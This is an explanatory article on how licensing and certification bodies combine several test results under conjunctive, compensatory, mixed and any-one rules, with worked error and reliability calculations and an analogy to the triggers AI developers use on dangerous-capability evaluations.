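# Conjunctive and compensatory decision rules across multiple tests

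## How several test results become one decision

When a decision rests on several test results, someone has to decide how to combine them. The two best-known methods are the conjunctive rule, under which a candidate must pass every test, and the compensatory rule, under which a strong result on one test can make up for a weak result on another. This choice comes up constantly in licensing and certification. A licence is permission to practise an occupation, usually from a government agency, while a certificate is usually voluntary and often awarded for more advanced skill. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, say that both are meant to protect the public by ensuring that practitioners have at least a minimum level of competence. Companies that build AI models now face the same choice when they run several tests for dangerous abilities on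 a model and have to decide which results call for stronger safeguards.

### Two candidates and four rules

Suppose a licensing examination has three separately scored parts, or *components*: a written paper on theory, a written paper on cases and a practical test, each with a maximum of 100 points. The *cut score*, the lowest score that counts as a pass, is 60 on every component. Anna scores 61, 62 and 61. Ben scores 57, 90 and 88.

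Under the *conjunctive rule*, a candidate passes only by reaching the cut score on every component. Anna passes, but Ben fails because he scored three points below the cut score on one paper.

The *compensatory rule* compares a *composite score*, a sum or weighted average of the component scores, with its own cut score. Suppose the licensing board uses the unweighted average and sets the cut score at 65. Ben's average is 78.3 and Anna's is 61.3, so now Ben passes and Anna fails.

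A *mixed rule* requires a passing composite score and also sets a lower minimum on each component, say 50. Ben still passes because his 57 is above the minimum. He would fail with a 45 on the theory paper, even though his average would still be 74.3. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes a narrower version, in which some credentialing programmes use a compensatory passing score but also require sufficient competence on one particular item or a small set of items.

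The last rule, the *any-one rule*, requires only one good result, so both candidates pass easily. The testing literature calls this rule complementary or disjunctive.

| Rule | Requirement in this example | Anna (61, 62, 61) | Ben (57, 90, 88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | At least 60 on every component | Pass | Fail |
| Compensatory | Average of at least 65 | Fail | Pass |
| Mixed | Average of at least 65, nothing below 50 | Fail | Pass |
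| Any-one | At least 60 on one component | Pass | Pass |

The results in this table depend heavily on the required average of 65. If the board had required an average of 60, Anna would pass under all four rules. Anyone who reaches every component's cut score has an average at least as high as the average of those cut scores. A compensatory rule with its cut score set at that average therefore passes everyone who passes under the conjunctive rule, and people like Ben as well. Whether the compensatory rule is more lenient depends on where the board sets the composite cut score.

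In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie give an example with cut scores of 26 for geometry and 30 for algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra fails under a conjunctive rule but passes under a compensatory one, because the six extra points in algebra make up for the six missing in geometry. They think such compensation makes sense in many academic subjects, because people are not equally good at everything. They think it makes no sense for English-language learners, because reading English very well should not compensate for being unable to speak it. So the choice of rule depends partly on whether one ability can substitute for another, which is not a statistical question.

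A rule can also fall between the conjunctive rule and the any-one rule, as when a university asks students to pass three of five courses.

### Observed scores, true scores and the two errors

Anna passed the theory paper by one point. On another day, with other questions, she might have failed it. The score that she actually got is her *observed score*, and classical test theory, the standard model of measurement error, treats it as the sum of two parts:

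observed score = true score + random error

A person's *true score* is the average they would earn over an unlimited number of strictly parallel forms of the same test, according to the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary*. This averaging removes the effect of luck but not of flaws in the test itself. For example, someone may give the right answer on a written test every time and still do the wrong thing with a patient.

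*Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores and not from error. Since the model takes the errors to be independent of the true scores, the two variances add up, and

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Most examiners would be happy with a theory paper that has a reliability of 0.84. If its scores have a standard deviation of 10, their variance is 100. True scores account for 84 of that and error for 16, so the error has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a competent candidate with a true score of 62 will fall below the cut score of 60 on about 31% of sittings.

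This leads to two kinds of error. A *false pass* occurs when a candidate passes although their true scores do not meet the standard, and a *false fail* occurs when a candidate fails although their true scores meet it.

| | True scores meet the standard | True scores do not meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate passes** | Correct pass | False pass |
| **Candidate fails** | False fail | Correct fail |

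Raising the cut score produces fewer false passes but more false fails, and lowering it does the opposite. Which error is worse depends on the case. Zieky and Perie say that for airline pilots, passing people who deserve to fail is clearly more harmful, but that in most academic settings the answer depends on values, and reasonable people will disagree. Margolis and colleagues point out that a false fail harms the candidate, while a false pass harms society. They add that a testing programme can estimate how uncertain its decisions are but cannot tell which candidates it has misclassified.

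With several components, someone also has to define "meeting the standard." Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied a medical examination in which students had to pass three components. They applied the same requirement to the true scores, so a competent student was one whose true score was high enough on all three. This definition is natural, but others are possible. Suppose Ben's true scores are the same as his observed scores of 57, 90 and 88. Failing him is correct if competence means reaching 60 on every component, but it is a false fail if competence means averaging at least 65.

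We can compare how many errors two rules make only after someone has decided which true scores deserve a pass. Even then, the rule that defines competence in terms of true scores may not be the best rule for detecting it from observed scores, which contain error. For example, a board could firmly believe that a doctor needs all three of the skills tested and still find that a different rule, applied to the observed scores, identifies those doctors more accurately.

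### Retakes

Few examinations give candidates only one chance. In logical terms a conjunctive rule is an "and": theory and cases and practical. A retake is an "or", as Möltner and colleagues note, since a student who may sit a test twice has passed it on succeeding at the first attempt or the second. With one retake per component, the full rule becomes:

(theory on attempt 1 or 2) and (cases on attempt 1 or 2) and (practical on attempt 1 or 2)

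When a conjunctive rule allows retakes, it applies an any-one rule to each test, because passing any one attempt is enough to pass that test. Ben only needs to retake the theory paper and score 60. Students taking the medical examination at Heidelberg University had up to three attempts at each component.

If Ben has studied since the last test, his true score has gone up and his pass may be correct. If he hasn't, only measurement error can change his result. With a true score of 57 and the same 4-point error, he has about a 23% chance of reaching 60 in a single sitting, but about a 54% chance of reaching it at least once in three. Margolis and colleagues list a higher rate of false passes among the consequences of retesting. A rule that looks strict may therefore be much less strict when candidates are allowed two retakes.

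### From examinations to AI triggers

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. One example is the ability to give someone with little training serious help in making a biological weapon. The threshold concerns what the model can actually do, which nobody observes directly, so it corresponds to a standard on the true scores.

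A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests a model for a dangerous ability. It may use questions about laboratory work, a simulated computer network for the model to break into, or a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. It produces an observed score, which depends on the tasks the testers chose, chance differences between runs, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability.

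A *trigger* is the rule that determines which evaluation results count as reaching the threshold. It serves the same purpose as a conjunctive or compensatory rule in an examination. A trigger might fire when a single evaluation is positive, meaning that the model scored at or above some alarm level, or only on the combined evidence of several evaluations.

The word "pass" can be confusing here because a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is bad, unlike a high score on an examination. A model "passes" when the developer clears it as safe because it scored *low*.

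Suppose a developer runs three biology evaluations and one comes out positive. One policy reads "we clear the model only if it is clear on every evaluation". Another reads "stronger safeguards apply if any one evaluation is positive". These are the same policy, although the first sounds conjunctive and the second sounds like its opposite. Under either wording, this model and any other with at least one positive result get the stronger safeguards, because "not A and not B and not C" is equivalent to "not (A or B or C)".

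If a trigger fires only when all three evaluations are positive, one reassuring result is enough to clear the model. This is the any-one rule for clearance, the easiest of the four to pass, even though requiring three positive results sounds demanding. A reader who sees the term "conjunctive rule" in a discussion of AI safeguards therefore needs to know whether the rule is for clearing the model or firing the trigger.

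The compensatory rule stays the same after the reversal, since the alarm still depends only on whether the composite reaches a set level. In the mixed rule, "and" becomes "or", so the trigger fires if the composite is high or if any single result is too high for the rest to offset.

| Examination | AI model |
|---|---|
| Component | Evaluation |
| Candidate meets the standard | Model is below the capability threshold |
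| Pass | Trigger stays silent |
| Fail | Trigger fires |
| Conjunctive rule | Trigger fires on any one positive result |
| Any-one rule | Trigger fires only if every result is positive |
| Compensatory rule | Trigger fires on a high composite |
| Mixed rule | Trigger fires on a high composite or one very high result |
| False pass | Missed alarm |
| False fail | False alarm |

A *missed alarm* occurs when a trigger does not fire for a dangerous model, and a *false alarm* occurs when it fires for a model that is not dangerous. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because their meanings depend on which result counts as positive. In the NCME glossary, a false positive is someone who meets the standard on the test but not in truth, or a false pass. When "positive" means that an evaluation has found a danger, a false positive is a false alarm, which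 corresponds to a false *fail*. Testing specialists sometimes also treat failing as the positive result, which makes an examination work like a trigger. Möltner and colleagues, for example, suggest viewing an examination as a diagnosis of incompetent students, where sensitivity is the probability of failing an incompetent student and specificity is the probability of passing a competent one.

The effect of repeated attempts also reverses. If testers run an evaluation five times and count the model's highest score, each run is another chance for the trigger to fire. But if a developer repeats only the evaluations that came out positive and accepts a later negative result instead, it gives the model a retake in Ben's sense, and missed alarms become more likely.

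### Across domains and within a domain

A *domain* is an area of dangerous ability with its own threshold, such as biology, cyber or AI research. Results can combine across domains or within one, and the same terms mean different things at these two levels.

Examinations also combine the two rules. Within a single written paper, the rule is usually compensatory, because the marks for the questions add up and a right answer makes up for a wrong one. Across a whole course of study, as Möltner and colleagues observe, the rule is conjunctive, because students must pass every subject to complete the degree.

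When an AI model is tested in several domains, there is usually little reason for a result in one to affect the decision in another. A model that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous if it is poor at biology, and averaging its cyber and biology scores would hide that danger. Similarly, good reading does not make up for a language learner's inability to speak. If each domain has its own threshold, a model that reaches any one of them needs that threshold's safeguards.

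Within a domain, it is less clear whether results should be pooled. If three biology evaluations are all meant to measure one ability, disagreement between them may be mostly noise. Pooling them is then like adding questions to a test, which Zieky and Perie say tends to make the score more reliable. But if the three cover separate abilities, each dangerous alone, pooling repeats the mistake of averaging biology with cyber. If they cover successive steps of one task, a model that fails at one step may be of little use for the whole task.

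A statement such as "one positive result is enough" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the result is for a single evaluation or a whole domain. For example, suppose a model has one positive result out of three in biology and none in cyber. One developer counts a domain as positive after any positive evaluation, another only after two out of three, and both apply stronger safeguards once any domain is positive. Both could accurately say that one positive domain is enough, but only the first would apply stronger safeguards to this model.

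## What licensing bodies require and what expert panels prefer

After decades of practice, licensing bodies still differ on which test results to pool and which to keep separate. Accountants in the United States have to pass every section of their exam, while lawyers in most states can make up for poor essays with good multiple-choice answers. The table gives four rules as of 2025 and one that ended in 2020. Boards revise these figures fairly often.

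| Credential | Components | What a candidate must reach | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified public accountant (CPA), US | Four sections | 75 on each section, on a scale of 0 to 99 | Retake the failed section only |
| Lawyer, under the Uniform Bar Examination | Multiple choice (50%), essays (30%), practical tasks (20%) | A total of 260 to 270 out of 400, depending on the state | Retake everything |
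| National Board certificate for experienced teachers | Subject knowledge (40%), three portfolio components (15%, 30%, 15%) | A weighted total of 110, and an average of 1.75 on both the knowledge test and the portfolio | Retake single components |
| Teacher, New Jersey | Subject test, college grades | The test's cut score, or slightly less with high grades | Retake the test |
| Doctor, US: Step 2 Clinical Skills (ended 2020) | Clinical work, communication, spoken English | A pass on all three in one sitting | Retake everything |

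### How the five rules work

The CPA examination is conjunctive. Every candidate takes auditing, financial accounting, and taxation and regulation, plus a fourth section chosen from business analysis, information systems and tax planning. Within a section, multiple-choice questions and longer simulated tasks add up to one score.

A candidate who fails one section of the CPA exam keeps the passes on the others for a limited time. In 2023 the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy raised the limit in its model rules from 18 months to 30, and many states followed. A candidate who doesn't pass the last section in time loses credit for the first and has to pass it again. The accountancy bodies designed the current version of the exam, in use since January 2024, because they reasoned that every new accountant needs the same core knowledge and some depth in one area. The licence is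 the same whichever area the candidate picks.

The Uniform Bar Examination is compensatory because no part has its own minimum score. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes it, and each state sets its own cut score for the total. The multiple-choice part is worth up to 200 points, and the two written parts together are worth up to 200. In New York, where the cut score is 266, someone with 120 points on the multiple-choice part passes with 146 on the written parts. Most states also require a separate test of professional ethics, and no bar examination score makes up for failing it, so the requirements for a law licence in those states are conjunctive as a whole.

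The NCBE planned to start replacing this examination in July 2026 with the NextGen bar examination, which also produces a single combined score. The task force that designed it justified the combined score in 2021 by arguing that strength in one area should be able to offset weakness in another, because the new examination would test knowledge and skills together and the abilities involved are interconnected.

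National Board certification is a mixed rule, though its minimums apply to groups of components and not to each one. The certificate is voluntary. Teachers take a test of subject knowledge and submit three portfolio components built around samples of students' work, videos of lessons, and evidence of how they use assessment. The required total of 110 works out at a weighted average of 2.75 on a scale that ends at 4.25. A teacher who only just reaches the minimum of 1.75 in subject knowledge therefore needs an average of about 3.4 on the portfolio:

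0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 3.42 = 2.75

The minimum for the portfolio applies to the average of its three components, so good work in the other two can offset a very weak video. Teachers can retake a single component, and the better score counts.

New Jersey lets high college grades offset a near miss on the subject test, and a high test score offset slightly low grades. Candidates for a licence normally need a grade average of 3.0 out of 4 and the test's cut score. Those with an average of 3.5 or more can score up to 5% below the cut score, and those with an average between 2.75 and 3.0 qualify if they score at least 10% above it. If the cut score is 160, candidates with the higher grades need at least 152 and those with the lower grades need at least 176.

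Step 2 Clinical Skills was part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Medical students examined twelve actors playing patients and received separate results for clinical work, communication and spoken English. They had to pass all three on the same day. A student who failed only communication had to repeat the whole examination and could then fail clinical work, which they had passed the first time. This made the conjunctive rule harsher than the one for accountants. The examination's sponsors suspended it in 2020 because of the pandemic and cancelled it in 2021. Margolis and colleagues list it among the main targets of opposition to testing in medicine.

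### The case for requiring every part

The content argument for a conjunctive rule is that people who rely on a licence holder are entitled to assume the holder can do everything the licence covers at least adequately. A state that licenses a doctor does not limit the doctor to the tasks they did well on. Margolis and colleagues compare this to a driving licence, which lets a new driver go straight into heavy traffic even though that may be unwise.

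The harm also comes from the missing skill. A patient who receives the wrong drug because the doctor misunderstood them isn't helped by the doctor's excellent knowledge of anatomy. Patients usually can't protect themselves by choosing another doctor, because they can't tell which part of the examination theirs did badly on.

The argument has three premises: each skill is necessary, a practitioner who lacks one harms the public, and the licence certifies that its holder has them all. I think most of the disagreement is about the first premise.

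 That premise is also the one that a licensing body can check.

The usual check is a practice analysis, a survey of what people in the profession do. American courts have looked at the same question. In a long-running case about New York's teacher certification tests, which Margolis and colleagues describe in detail, the judge doubted that a test covering the whole of the liberal arts was relevant to every teacher, since a science teacher may not need to know about fine arts. The court rejected that test but later accepted the evidence for a narrower one on reading and writing, possibly because it is hard to argue that teachers don't need those skills.

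A job may also require a skill that not everyone doing it needs to have. In 2014 a court told a chiropractic college to give a visually impaired student a sighted assistant to read X-rays. Somebody has to read the X-rays, but in the court's view it doesn't have to be the chiropractor. The case for giving a skill a separate cut score is much weaker when a colleague can supply that skill.

Specialisation raises a similar problem. Some certification programmes let doctors narrow the examination to the area they work in. Margolis and colleagues give the example of a cancer specialist who answers questions mainly about breast cancer but receives a general oncology certificate. Patients may not realise how narrow the examination was. But the doctor's answers about cancers they never treat would be a poor guide to the care their patients will get. A conjunctive rule suits the general certificate,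 but it might be better to issue a narrower one.

### The case for letting strengths offset weaknesses

Defenders of compensatory rules argue from how professionals work. A lawyer advising a client uses legal knowledge, research, judgement and writing together, and someone who is slow at one of these can often reach the right advice by being good at the others. In one study that Margolis and colleagues cite, physicians consulted reference material for about 30% of the patients they saw, so a doctor's failure to remember something does not always lead to worse care.

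How testing bodies study a profession affects how separate its skills appear. Some list the tasks that practitioners perform and ask a sample of them how often each comes up and how much it matters. This method is quick and broad, but it breaks the work into small pieces and can miss the thinking that connects them. Others start from the problems that practitioners solve and the settings they work in. In medicine, the result could be a grid with the emergency department and the outpatient clinic along one side and knowledge and communication along the other. Margolis and colleagues think the grid probably suits the professions better. The grid also makes it harder to see any one skill as a separate requirement, because most of the boxes need several skills.

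The other argument for compensation is that examinations are often divided into parts only for convenience. The bar examination separates multiple-choice questions from essays because examiners score them differently, but both cover much of the same law. No client suffers because their lawyer is bad at multiple-choice questions as such, so a separate cut score for that part would treat a question format as a professional skill. Margolis and colleagues say that testing organisations usually build an examination to measure a discipline as a whole, which makes the total score the best measure of someone's knowledge of it. Scores on small sections also contain more error, which is a statistical reason to pool them.

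These arguments give little support for compensation when a part measures a skill that nothing else can replace, such as spoken English in Step 2 Clinical Skills. The two content arguments are therefore largely compatible, since they apply to different ways of dividing an examination. Compensation suits parts that differ in question format or cover overlapping topics, while separate requirements suit skills that every practitioner needs and that strength elsewhere can't make up for.

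Mixed rules are meant for the harder cases in between. The National Board's minimum of 1.75 is far below the average of 2.75 that a teacher needs overall. Under this rule, a strong portfolio can make up for ordinary subject knowledge but not for a near-total lack of it. The minimum is difficult to choose. If it is very low, hardly anybody fails because of it, and the rule is compensatory in practice. If it is close to the required average, the rule is nearly conjunctive.

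### What professional standards ask for

The main American reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations published in 2014. It does not prescribe a rule, but it calls for licensing bodies to tell candidates how they will combine the scores, preferably before the examination. Candidates should know whether they need a minimum score on each part or only a minimum total, and roughly how much each part counts.

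A component's influence on the overall score depends on how widely its scores are spread as well as on its stated weight. Suppose a board averages two papers with equal weights, and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on the first and 5 on the second. A candidate who is one standard deviation above the mean on the first paper gains 7.5 points on the average, but one who is equally far above the mean on the second, in standard deviations, gains only 2.5. The first paper therefore has three times as much influence, even though each has a stated weight of 50%. A board can avoid this by putting both papers on a common scale before averaging them, as the bar examination does by converting the written scores to the scale of the multiple-choice part.

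The *Standards* also call for evidence about the decision itself. Margolis and colleagues quote the statement that "the consistency of decisions on whether to certify is of primary importance". Decision consistency means how often candidates would get the same result, pass or fail, on an equivalent examination. A rule with several components needs evidence of this for the combined decision, as well as a reliability for each component. A board could have four quite reliable sections and still not know how often the combined rule would give the same candidate a different result. Small programmes often have too few candidates to estimate this well.

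When candidates retake an examination, a board may count their best, latest or average score. Margolis and colleagues list all three as options that testing specialists have discussed for controlling false passes. Another option is a higher cut score on later attempts, but they warn that this could raise legal problems because two candidates with the same score would get different results.

The *Standards* say that the level needed to pass should depend on the knowledge and skills the work requires, not on how many people the profession would like to admit. But Margolis and colleagues cite a 1989 finding that boards often lowered cut scores on licensing tests when there were too few practitioners to meet demand. The same pressure could affect the choice of rule, because switching from a conjunctive rule to a compensatory one can raise the pass rate without anyone announcing a lower standard.

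### Asking a panel which rule it wants

Since the *Standards* leave the choice open, boards usually turn to panels of experts. Most panels only set a cut score for one test, either by estimating how a barely competent candidate would do on the questions or by looking at candidates' work. *A System of Performance Standards* (2016) reports a classification that adds a third kind of method, in which panelists judge *score profiles*. A profile is a candidate's set of scores on all the components, such as 4 on lesson planning and 1 on assessment. Only this kind of method can show which combinations of scores a panel would accept.

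Richard Jaeger, who worked on standard setting for the National Board, used a method called *judgmental policy capturing*. Researchers show each panelist a large number of profiles and ask for an overall rating of each one. The panelist never has to explain the ratings. The researchers then fit a statistical model that predicts the ratings from the scores. For two exercises, the simplest model is

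rating = a + b₁ × (score on exercise 1) + b₂ × (score on exercise 2)

The values of b₁ and b₂ show how much weight the panelist gave to each exercise, whether or not the panelist was aware of it. In *Setting performance standards for National Board assessments* (2008), Jaeger describes a two-stage version, using the art teachers' certificate as the example. A more direct method turned out to be cheaper, but the National Board work used policy capturing because it was closer to everyday judgements.

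The direct alternative is to ask panelists what their rule is. Plake, Hambleton and Jaeger (1997) proposed the *dominant profile judgment* method for doing this in *A New Standard-Setting Method for Performance Assessments*. They designed it for assessments that score each exercise on several levels, not just as right or wrong. The organisers help panelists put their policy into words, and the policy can be compensatory, conjunctive or both. For example, a panel might require a teacher to earn at least 12 points over five exercises, with no more than one score of 1.

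These methods can produce different rules even when the panelists have exactly the same views. Suppose that a panelist believes in a purely conjunctive standard and always gives a profile the lower of its two scores. There are two exercises, each scored from 1 to 4, and the panelist rates all 16 possible profiles. The best-fitting equation of the kind shown above is

rating = 0.5 × (score 1) + 0.5 × (score 2) − 0.625

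This equation accounts for 73% of the variation in the ratings, which looks like a good fit, and a researcher could easily conclude that the panelist wants a compensatory rule with equal weights. But look at what it does to two particular teachers:

| Profile | Panelist's rating | Rating predicted by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1 | 1.875 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1.375 |

The panelist prefers the second teacher, but the equation ranks the first higher. Nobody would have made this mistake if the panelist had stated the rule.

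Adding the gap between the two scores to the equation makes it fit this example perfectly, because the lower score equals half the sum of the two minus half the gap. But the researcher has to think of including the gap and has to show the panel enough uneven profiles. When the two scores are equal, as in 2 and 2 or 3 and 3, there is no weakness to offset, so a conjunctive panelist and a compensatory one can give identical ratings.

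Asking panelists directly has a different weakness, because they may state a rule that they would not apply. It is easier to agree that no teacher should have a score of 1 on anything than to turn away an actual teacher with four excellent scores and a single 1. A sensible precaution is to apply the stated rule to a set of profiles, show the panelists who passes and who fails, and let them revise it. Using both methods with the same people would be better still, because it would show any disagreement between their stated rule and their ratings.

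### How much weight a panel's preference can bear

Zieky and Perie say that research suggests 10 to 15 judges for a panel that sets cut scores. With so few judges, a clear majority can arise by chance. If a profession were evenly divided over whether to require a minimum on every component, about 39% of randomly chosen panels of 12 would still split 8 to 4 or more unevenly in one direction or the other. An 8 to 4 vote for such a minimum is therefore weak evidence that most of the profession favours it. Margolis and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with different panels where a programme has the resources.

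It also matters who is on the panel. Established practitioners may prefer a high standard because it keeps competitors out, while teachers in training programmes may prefer a low one because their students' results reflect on them. Recently licensed people know best what a beginner can do, but some of them want the next group to face whatever they faced. Margolis and colleagues report a recommendation to include equal numbers from these three groups. This balances the groups' interests without removing them, and it leaves out patients and clients, who usually lack the expertise to judge test questions. Patients and clients may be better able to judge score profiles, because someone who cannot say how hard a pharmacology question is can still have a reasonable view on whether a doctor should be allowed to offset poor communication with good knowledge.

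The board makes the final decision. Zieky and Perie treat a panel's cut score as provisional and say policymakers may adjust it, for instance because they think wrongly failing someone is worse than wrongly passing them. They also say there is no "true" cut score for a perfect panel to find. There seems to be no "true" combination rule either, at least to the extent that the choice depends on values.

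Part of the choice between rules is empirical. Margolis and colleagues use a distinction by Michael Kane, a specialist in test validity, between two assumptions behind any cut score. The first is that the standard is appropriate for its purpose, which is partly a question of values and one on which a panel's opinion is good evidence. The second is that the score corresponds to that standard, which researchers can test with data. A panel that rejects every profile containing a 1 has addressed only the question of values. Panelists treat the scores they see as exact, so their decision doesn't show how many of those 1s belong to teachers whose true score is 2, or how many teachers with a true score of 1 received a 2 by chance. Working out which rule makes fewer false passes and false fails requires the reliability of each component and the correlations between them, which have to be estimated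 from data rather than from expert judgment.

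## How the number, reliability and correlation of tests change the errors

The errors of a conjunctive rule are easiest to calculate when a candidate's luck on one part of an examination has nothing to do with their luck on another. The chance of passing every part is then the product of the single chances:

P(pass all n parts) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a competent candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of five parts, they pass all five with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774. They therefore fail the examination 22.6% of the time, although they fail each part only 5% of the time. A candidate who is equally good at four parts but deficient in the fifth, with only a 30% chance of passing it, passes the examination 0.95⁴ × 0.30 = 24.4% of the time.

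| Number of parts | Competent candidate fails | Candidate deficient in one part passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 11.3% |

Adding parts produces more false fails and fewer false passes, but it doesn't make the test better at distinguishing the competent candidate from the deficient one. The extra parts test things the deficient candidate is good at, so they fail these parts only through bad luck, and just as often as the competent candidate does. At every length in the table, the competent candidate is about 3.2 times as likely to pass as the deficient one.

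A candidate also needs a true score well above the cut score to have a 95% chance of passing each part. On the theory paper described earlier, with a cut score of 60 and an error of 4 points, the candidate needs a true score of about 66.6. Someone with a true score of 62 on five such papers meets the standard on all of them, but has a 69% chance of passing each one and only a 16% chance of passing all five.

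The product formula holds for one person with fixed true scores as long as the errors on each part are independent, even if the skills tested are related. Across a whole group, people who are good at one part are often good at the others, so more people pass everything than we would get by multiplying the group's pass rates. If half of all candidates pass each of two parts and scores follow a bell curve, 25% pass both when the scores are uncorrelated, 33% at a correlation of 0.5, and 41% at 0.85. (A correlation of 0 means that scores on one part don't help predict scores on the other, and 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly.)

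Errors on different parts are sometimes correlated. A fever, for example, can lower a candidate's scores on every part taken that day. When failures are concentrated in the same candidates, fewer competent candidates fail at least one part. In the extreme case, where one bad day decides all five results, a competent candidate's chance of failing at least one part falls from 22.6% to 5%, the same as for a single part.

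### What retakes do to both errors

If a candidate may attempt a part m times, and their true score stays the same, the chance of passing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With two retakes (three attempts in all), the competent candidate's chance of passing each part rises from 95% to 99.99%, and they fail the examination only about 0.06% of the time. The deficient candidate's chance of passing the weak part rises from 30% to 65.7%, and they pass the whole examination about 66% of the time. The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidates, 900 competent and 100 deficient in one part.

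| Attempts allowed per part | Competent candidate fails | Deficient candidate passes | False fails per 1,000 | False passes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 24.4% | 204 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 50.5% | 11 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 65.7% | 1 | 66 |

On the first retake, 193 competent people and 26 deficient ones pass, which many boards would consider a good trade. On the second, only about 11 more competent people pass, along with another 15 deficient ones. By that point, a competent candidate is only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as a deficient one.

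These figures assume that candidates keep the parts they have passed, as accountants do for a limited time. If they have to repeat the whole examination, as in the bar examination, the competent candidate fails all three attempts 1.2% of the time and the deficient one passes 57% of the time. Repeating everything is a little better at stopping deficient candidates, but it retests people on skills they have already shown.

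### Any one part, or at least k of them

Under the any-one rule, a candidate fails only by failing every part, so

P(pass at least one of n parts) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the retake formula with different parts in place of repeated attempts. Someone with only a 5% chance on each of five parts passes at least one of them 22.6% of the time, as often as the competent candidate fails at least one. More parts therefore cause more false passes under the any-one rule and more false fails under the conjunctive rule. If the parts are evaluations of an AI model and one positive result fires the trigger, the formula gives the false-alarm rate for a harmless model. Douglas (2007), in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, simulated both rules and found that they often gave opposite results.

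For a rule that requires at least k passes out of n, we add up the chances of getting exactly k, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. If every part has the same chance p,

P(pass at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j parts out of n. With unequal chances there is no such short formula, and we have to add up the probability of every combination with enough passes. The table does this for five parts and three candidates.

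| Rule | 95% on every part | 95% on four, 30% on one | 30% on every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 77.4% | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| All five, with two retakes each | 99.9% | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| At least four | 97.7% | 86.6% | 3.1% |
| At least three | 99.9% | 99.0% | 16.3% |
| Any one | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 83.2% |

Excusing a single failure cuts the competent candidate's failure rate from 22.6% to 2.3% and still stops almost everyone who is weak throughout. That makes a "four out of five" rule very attractive when the parts are interchangeable. But it also passes 87% of people with one serious gap, because it excuses one failure. If the fifth part tests whether a doctor can communicate with patients, the rule has nearly the same effect as dropping that part.

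### Why averaging helps

Averaging reduces the effect of luck because lucky and unlucky scores on different papers partly cancel. If k papers have independent errors of the same size, the error in their average is the error of one paper divided by √k. For example, if four papers each have an error of 4 points, their average has an error of 2 points.

Someone with a true score of 62 on all four papers reaches 60 on every paper only 23% of the time, but their average reaches 60 about 84% of the time. Someone with a true score of 58 on all four has a 31% chance of passing a single paper by luck, but only a 16% chance of passing on the average. Averaging therefore reduces both errors, at least for people whose true scores are similar across papers.

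A total is not always more reliable than its parts, because reliability depends on the true differences between people as well as on the errors, and averaging can shrink both. If knowledge of law and skill at drafting are unrelated, many people will be strong in one and weak in the other, and their averages will be close together.

The algebra is short. First put all k components on a common scale, so that each has a variance of 1. If each has reliability r, then each has an error variance of 1 − r. Let c be the average correlation between the components. For the average of all k,

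error variance = (1 − r) / k

total variance = (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

Dividing the error variance by the total variance gives the share that is due to error, and the rest is the reliability of the composite:

composite reliability = 1 − (1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Here is what it gives for four components with a reliability of 0.7 each:

| Average correlation | Error variance of the average | Total variance of the average | Composite reliability |
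|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.400 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.550 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.775 | 0.90 |

The error variance falls from 0.3 for a single component to 0.075 in every row. But at a correlation of 0, the total variance also falls by a factor of four, so the composite is exactly as reliable as one component. The last row is the best possible case, because two tests with independent errors and a reliability of 0.7 can't correlate more than 0.7 with each other. In that row, the components all measure the same thing, and the formula reduces to Spearman–Brown, which test developers use to predict how much lengthening a test will raise its reliability.

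If scores are normally distributed and the cut score is at the mean, a composite with a reliability of 0.70 puts about 18% of people on the wrong side of the cut, judged by their true average. With a reliability of 0.86, this falls to about 12%. A composite of four uncorrelated components therefore misclassifies about 18% of people, the same share as one component alone.

### How far the claim holds in practice

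Supporters of compensation often argue that averages are more reliable, so Yocarini (2019) examined this claim in *Testing in Higher Education*. Erasmus University Rotterdam had begun to let first-year psychology students offset a low grade in one course with a high grade in another. Yocarini objects that the claim holds only if the tests are highly correlated, that about eight courses may be too few for the errors to cancel, and that errors differ in size. For example, weak students guess more on multiple-choice questions, so luck affects their scores more.

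The objection about correlation is the most serious, but a fairly modest correlation is enough to answer it. Yocarini considers 0.3 realistic for courses in such a programme. If eight course tests each have a reliability of 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.87 at that correlation, and 0.76 even at a correlation of 0.1. The objection about the number of tests seems weaker, because the errors don't have to cancel completely. Averaging eight equally reliable tests reduces the typical error by about 65%.

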